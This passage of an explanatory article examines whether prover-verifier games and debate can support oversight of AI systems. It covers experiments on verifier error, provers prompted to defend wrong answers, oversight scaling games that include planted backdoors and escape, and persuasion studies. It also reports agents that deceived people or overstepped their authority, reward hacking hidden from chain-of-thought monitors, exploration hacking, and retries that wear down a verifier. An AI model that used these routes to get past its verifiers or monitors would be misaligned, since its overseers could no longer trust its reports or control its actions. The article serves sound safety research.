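| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 8.9% |

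The full multiplication misses the first target because the person might make a mistake, and no second check would catch it. The five small checks meet both targets, but four checks would miss the first target and six would miss the second.

This advantage depends on how demanding Zhang and colleagues assumed each task to be. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, the limits on both its errors would be 3.4 per cent, comfortably within the targets. Small checks work better only when each is enough easier than the full multiplication to offset the reduced effort per check and the extra chances to reject a true claim. Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

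Nobody has measured *a* or *c* for people reviewing a language model's claims in this way. An average, such as the accuracy of the contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each maths solution, would not establish *c*. The bound has to hold against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check, or one that is good at persuading people.

An honest prover may also make mistakes. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models try to prove true claims to verifiers that ran exact, prescribed checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an average of 21 out of 40 tasks that required probabilistic, multi-round protocols. In the run they analysed most closely, it had found the right method for eight of the tasks it failed. Even a verifier that makes no mistakes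 may therefore reject many true claims because the prover carries out the protocol badly.

The model also doesn't cover the example of a program written to meet a request in ordinary English, because Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input.

### Language models in both roles

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, tries a looser kind of review called prover-verifier deliberation. The prover and verifier are both language models, and neither learns from the exchange. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover may defend that claim or change its answer. If the verifier is still challenging after 12 turns, the exchange ends in rejection.

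A system could trust and report the answers that the verifier accepted without revision, and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. Sedoc and colleagues tested this on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier. The verifier accepted 52 per cent of the answers without revision, and 59.0 per cent of these were right, compared with 31.0 per cent of the others.

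The difference was largest in mathematics, where 76.7 per cent of the accepted answers and 27.6 per cent of the others were right. In physics, two-thirds of the accepted answers were wrong, as were an even larger share of the others. In engineering the pattern was reversed, with 5 of the 16 accepted answers right (31.2 per cent) and 5 of the 9 others (55.6 per cent). With only 25 questions, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

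They also used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The table combines results from both tests and also shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer without revision when that answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Questions | Prover, verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
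|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |

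On GPQA, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the Claude and GPT pairs. The Gemini prover was right so often that its verifier had few wrong answers to reject. These figures can vary between runs. In another run with Sonnet and Haiku, the verifier accepted 77 per cent of the answers instead of 55 per cent, and 84.2 per cent of the accepted answers were right.

On the harder exam, Haiku accepted Sonnet's wrong answers slightly more often than its right ones, though this could be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Detecting such a reversal means comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the others, which Zhang and colleagues say in their later paper requires correct labels. Sedoc and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the reversal as a warning sign that a developer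 can see without knowing the correct answers.

A simpler method also competes well with the dialogue. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept only the unanimous answers. This covered 72 per cent of the questions, and 91.5 per cent of those answers were right. A version of the dialogue with a stricter verifier covered 65 per cent, and 89.9 per cent of those answers were right, but it needed only about six model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods catch different mistakes. The verifier did not accept eight of the 12 unanimous answers that were wrong.

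### Provers that defend wrong answers

Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover defends the answer it believes. For their September paper, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one, without telling Haiku about the change. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1 per cent). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1 per cent). The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

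Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes than of its deliberate ones: 7 out of 47, or 15 per cent. This is possibly because honest mistakes occur on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely to be confused, while the deliberate ones covered easy questions too. A prover that could choose which questions to lie about might fool Haiku more often than Sonnet did in either case.

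None of these results bounds the soundness error. The theorem requires checks with a known chance of exposing any false claim, but Haiku chose its own questions and could accept without asking any. The tests also used only two sets of instructions and averaged the results over 198 questions, whereas soundness has to hold for every prover and every false claim.

Allowing retries makes the verifier more likely to accept a false answer. One version of the dialogue gives the prover up to six attempts and keeps the first answer that the verifier accepts without revision. If a false answer had a 9.1 per cent chance of being accepted at each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would be accepted within six attempts about 44 per cent of the time. In Sedoc and colleagues' runs with Sonnet, retries raised the share of questions with an accepted answer from 54.5 to 79.8 per cent, but lowered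 the accuracy of those answers from 93.5 to 88.6 per cent.

The results also can't replace measurements of people, who responded differently from language models in Carro and colleagues' debates. Model verifiers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such verifiers, reports one that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong solutions to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. In another experiment it covers, single symbols or stock opening phrases made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6 per cent of the time on average.

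Model verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If nine verifiers each accepted a false claim 10 per cent of the time and erred independently, all nine would accept it one time in a billion. The review cites a finding that nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent votes. Two independent verifiers with the same 10 per cent error rate would both accept the false claim one time in a hundred.

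## How well do these settings match the oversight of real AI systems?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers already knew the right answers and the prover could only write. AI systems in 2026 also give advice, do research and operate computers. Whether prover-verifier games could help oversee that work depends on several assumptions, some much safer than others.

### Correct answers to learn from

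A learned verifier needs ground-truth labels during training. These are easy to get for maths problems with known answers and for programs with tests, but usually hard to get for advice. If someone asks a model how to invest a pension, the result may take decades to appear, and a good plan can still lose money.

Experts could often work out the right answers to research questions, but doing so would take a great deal of time. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. They expect its typical tasks to take a person 5 to 15 days. At 250 working days a year, labelling 1,000 such tasks would take 20 to 60 years of expert work.

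Developers would therefore have to train the verifier on tasks with labels and hope that its skill transfers to tasks without them. There is little evidence that it would. Kirchner and colleagues' results, for example, come from a single set of school maths problems. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges on mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but warn that the results may not generalise to questions without known answers. A judge who spots arithmetic slips well may still miss a misleading choice of experiment.

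Debate partly avoids the need for correct answers, because a person only has to judge the last step and that judgement serves as the training signal. But developers then need reliable judges. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, but the prover would learn to exploit systematic ones.

### The gap between prover and verifier

The classical theorems allow the prover to be far more capable than the verifier, but learned verifiers seem to need a smaller gap. In the OpenAI experiments, training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows.

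They had language models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop an opponent:

- Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- Backdoor Code: an auditor looks for a hidden flaw that the opponent has planted in a program.
- Mafia: five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a story narrated by another model.

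Each model received an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, for its skill in each role. If the opponent's rating is *d* points above the guard's, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The guard's chance of success is 50 per cent if it and its opponent have equal ratings, and 9 per cent if the guard is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability, and used these to predict the guard's success against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

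| Game | Predicted success | Success with random play |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost none |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Almost none |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Almost none |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge could do almost as well by guessing at random. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. But in Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than auditors.

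One response to a large gap is to have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose a guard has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If the system to be overseen is 500 points above the guard in general ability, it leads by 300 points in a direct contest, and the guard wins 15 per cent of the time.

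With one intermediate model halfway up, the opponent leads by only 50 points at each stage. Each stage succeeds 43 per cent of the time, and both succeed 18 per cent of the time. With two intermediate models, each of the three stages succeeds 55 per cent of the time, but all three succeed 16 per cent of the time. Each extra stage makes the individual contests easier but adds another chance to fail. The predictions in the table already use the best number of stages.

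These predictions are rough. Even the strongest attackers in Backdoor Code won little more than half of their games against the weakest auditors, so the 10.0 per cent figure seems to come from extending the fitted lines beyond the pairs tested. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and they misbehaved because they were prompted to.

Developers could also limit how far AI systems surpass human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards for doing so. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows, but the proposal leaves open how to enforce them.

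OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A prover's advantage over its verifier could therefore grow without any change in the prover's perplexity.

### Provers that act

In a prover-verifier game, a false message does no harm unless the verifier accepts it. But an agent with access to a computer can delete a file before reporting on it, and rejecting the report won't bring the file back. The agent may also be able to alter the records that the verifier reads, whereas the theorems assume that the verifier has a reliable copy of the input.

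The *june 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In August 2026, METR also found that agents in one test seemed motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

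In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also push ahead with a task without asking for permission.

An overseer can make the oversight of an agent more like a prover-verifier game by treating each proposed action as a claim that the action is safe and within the agent's instructions. The agent may then proceed only if the verifier accepts. This check is much weaker if the agent can try again after a rejection. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves 1 per cent of harmful actions, independently each time. An agent that proposes 100 harmful actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, compared with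 1 per cent if the first rejection stops it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes training guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. The guidelines recommend a monitoring system that can automatically pause a run before it leads to harm, and tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts. These measures would limit repeated attempts and give the verifier a more reliable record. They wouldn't deal with a harmful plan whose steps each look innocent, and Buhl and colleagues think other methods might be necessary for that problem.

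### Persuading the judge

If a person is the verifier, the prover's messages may sway them for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of their experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, chatted with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

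The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, while AI systems moved them 12.9 points further. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI system by about 21 pence.

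The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

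A judge who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones can't provide soundness. But these participants gave opinions on policies rather than judging facts, and they had no opponent to point out false claims. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an unaided person facing a single adviser than about a well-designed protocol, in which the person might have to check only one small step against a record.

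Word limits, like those that Kenton and colleagues set for critics, should help too, because they leave less room for factual detail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such detail increased persuasion more than personalisation or a larger model did. But the restricted AI system was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. The effect of the AI conversations fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this doesn't help a judge who has to decide straight after reading.

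### Training on the text that the verifier reads

A prover-verifier game is designed to change the text that the verifier reads. This is useful when the text is a proof, but risky when it is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model for reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o was much better at detecting this when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

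Here a weaker model successfully oversees a stronger one because the stronger one often writes down what it is doing. If training rewarded the stronger model for reasoning that the weaker model approved of, it might learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep cheating. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A developer who used the chain of thought as the prover's message would break this rule.

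The two approaches are compatible if the model reasons in private and then writes a separate proof, and the verifier scores only the proof. A separate translator, like Kim and Lee's, would keep the reasoning and the proof further apart. If one network writes both, training it to write convincing proofs may also change how it reasons, since the two tasks share the same weights.

Developers have also found it hard to keep a model's reasoning hidden from graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

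OpenAI had similar accidents, in which it graded chains of thought during RL. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the analysis. But OpenAI expects that enough grading pressure on the chain of thought would reduce monitorability, and a prover-verifier game played on the chain of thought would apply that pressure throughout training.

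### Teaching a model to deceive

Some versions of the game also train a model to deceive. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the helpful and sneaky provers share weights, so a malicious user or a faulty prompt might get the helpful prover to write convincing wrong solutions, as the sneaky one was trained to do. Under OpenAI's guidelines for ordinary training, by contrast, developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks.

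A developer could reduce this risk by giving the sneaky role to a separate network and never releasing it. This is feasible, since Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers to test their frozen verifiers. AI labs already use adversarial models in other ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to break out of the isolated environments where the company trains and tests models.

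Those exercises test software for weaknesses that engineers can then fix. A sneaky prover is trained to find weaknesses in a verifier that may stand in for a human judge, whose weaknesses are harder to fix. Training the prover only on maths or code would be safer than training it on arguments about what people should do, but would also prepare the verifier for fewer kinds of deception.

### Proof of which model answered

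Cryptography can guarantee that a particular model produced an answer, but this is easy to confuse with a guarantee that the answer is correct. A company could publish a fingerprint of a model's weights and attach to every answer a proof that this model produced it from the user's prompt. The user could then be confident that the company hadn't secretly substituted a cheaper or less thoroughly tested model.

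A proof that the model was run faithfully would not be evidence that its answer is right. If the model recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, the proof is still valid because the model did recommend it. If someone has trained the model to plant subtle bugs, it will plant them when run faithfully. For an agent, the proof also wouldn't establish that the web pages and files the agent read were genuine.

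Such proofs could still support a learned verifier by showing that a verifier with exactly the tested weights accepted a particular output. This matters because test results apply only to those weights. The proof would not reduce the verifier's error rate, so a verifier that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of false claims would still do so. Producing the proof may also take a lot of computation. In 2022, Woodcock and colleagues found that general proof systems seemed limited to fairly small computations, while a large language model performs billions of operations for each word it writes.

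### From a game to a safety case

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI research agent that is slightly more capable than people and trained by debate. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, and it sends back a paper after perhaps 12 hours of work, which replaces one to two weeks of human labour. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

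A theorem about a debate game might establish that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium. To justify using the agent, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

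The first claim is difficult because training may settle at a local equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a rewarding strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, if a debater never pointed out a certain kind of flaw, rewards would level off and training would appear to have finished.

One test Buhl and colleagues propose is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward then falls sharply, the opponent had been leaving good arguments unused. But an opponent that avoids those arguments on purpose could keep avoiding them during the extra training. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to rule it out reliably.

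For the second claim, they compare debate with an ideal procedure that would follow up every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge assess each branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same results despite obfuscated arguments, and that the ideal procedure would usually be right. It might not be, because a debater could define a term differently in two branches so that each looks sound and no judge sees both.

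The third claim relies on training that continues while the agent is in use. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers update the model after every *k* steps. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, *T* the total number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that remains after training. Leaving out constant factors, the agent's total shortfall compared with an aligned system is then at most

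ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

The first term covers mistakes that the updates correct, and this term divided by *T* shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The second term is ρε′ per decision, however long the agent runs. The developer therefore has to keep ρ small, which is one purpose of the isolated data centre.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a run. Suppose a run consists of 200 actions, 1 per cent of actions are bad, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, this happens in about one run in 25,000. But the same average error rate allows 2,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs, enough to sabotage 200 runs if they came in groups of ten.

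Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, and they rely on the resets to stop runs from coordinating. Errors could still cluster without coordination if the agent always errs on one kind of question and the judges never notice. The limit on errors would have to hold within each run as well as on average.

The safety case sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques and applies only where a few errors can't do great harm. It works through only one of three dangers, leaving aside malicious code in the agent's output and escape from the data centre. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that research on alignment safety cases tends to justify a system after its development, whereas a safety case should help people manage hazards throughout a system's life. The sketch partly avoids this objection because checking and retraining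 continue after deployment.

In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and in November it said it had introduced them. OpenAI describes several layers of protection rather than a single guarantee, and says that during research it relies heavily on isolation because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. A verifier trained in a game could be one of these layers even if it made too many errors to be the only one.

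### Which tasks fit best

The table ranks kinds of work by how well they fit the assumptions of prover-verifier games, starting with the best.

| Task | What can settle a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Proof-checking software | The formal statement may not express what people meant |
| Written mathematics | Known answers, or experts who mark the reasoning | A correct answer can hide faulty reasoning |
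| Programs | Tests and expert review | Untested inputs and unstated requirements |
| Research | Experts, often after days of work | Few labels, and judges with shared blind spots |
| Advice | Sometimes the outcome, years later | Outcomes depend partly on luck |
| Open-ended agent work | Partial checks on actions and results | Actions take effect before anyone can judge the whole |

Formal proofs fit best but have the least need for a learned verifier, because software can already check every step. A learned verifier is likely to be more useful for written mathematics and programs, where developers can get labels for training but users often need a verdict on new work that has no label.

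The evidence on programs is mixed. In Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game, more capable attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder for auditors to detect than those of weaker attackers. But these backdoors were often easy for people to spot, and they were simple changes to short programs, whereas real attacks can spread across many files.

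When an AI system does research, a verifier may be able to check individual calculations and citations while experts judge the choice of question and method. When the system gives advice, the verifier may be able to check the stated facts but not whether the recommendation suits the person.

Open-ended agent work, such as running a company's customer service for a month, fits these settings worst. The agent acts as well as writes, its situation keeps changing, and nobody can list in advance everything it should avoid. A developer can make parts of the work easier to check by testing the agent's code before it runs, or by requiring approval for anything that can't be undone. But someone still has to judge whether the month's actions, taken together, were what the company wanted.
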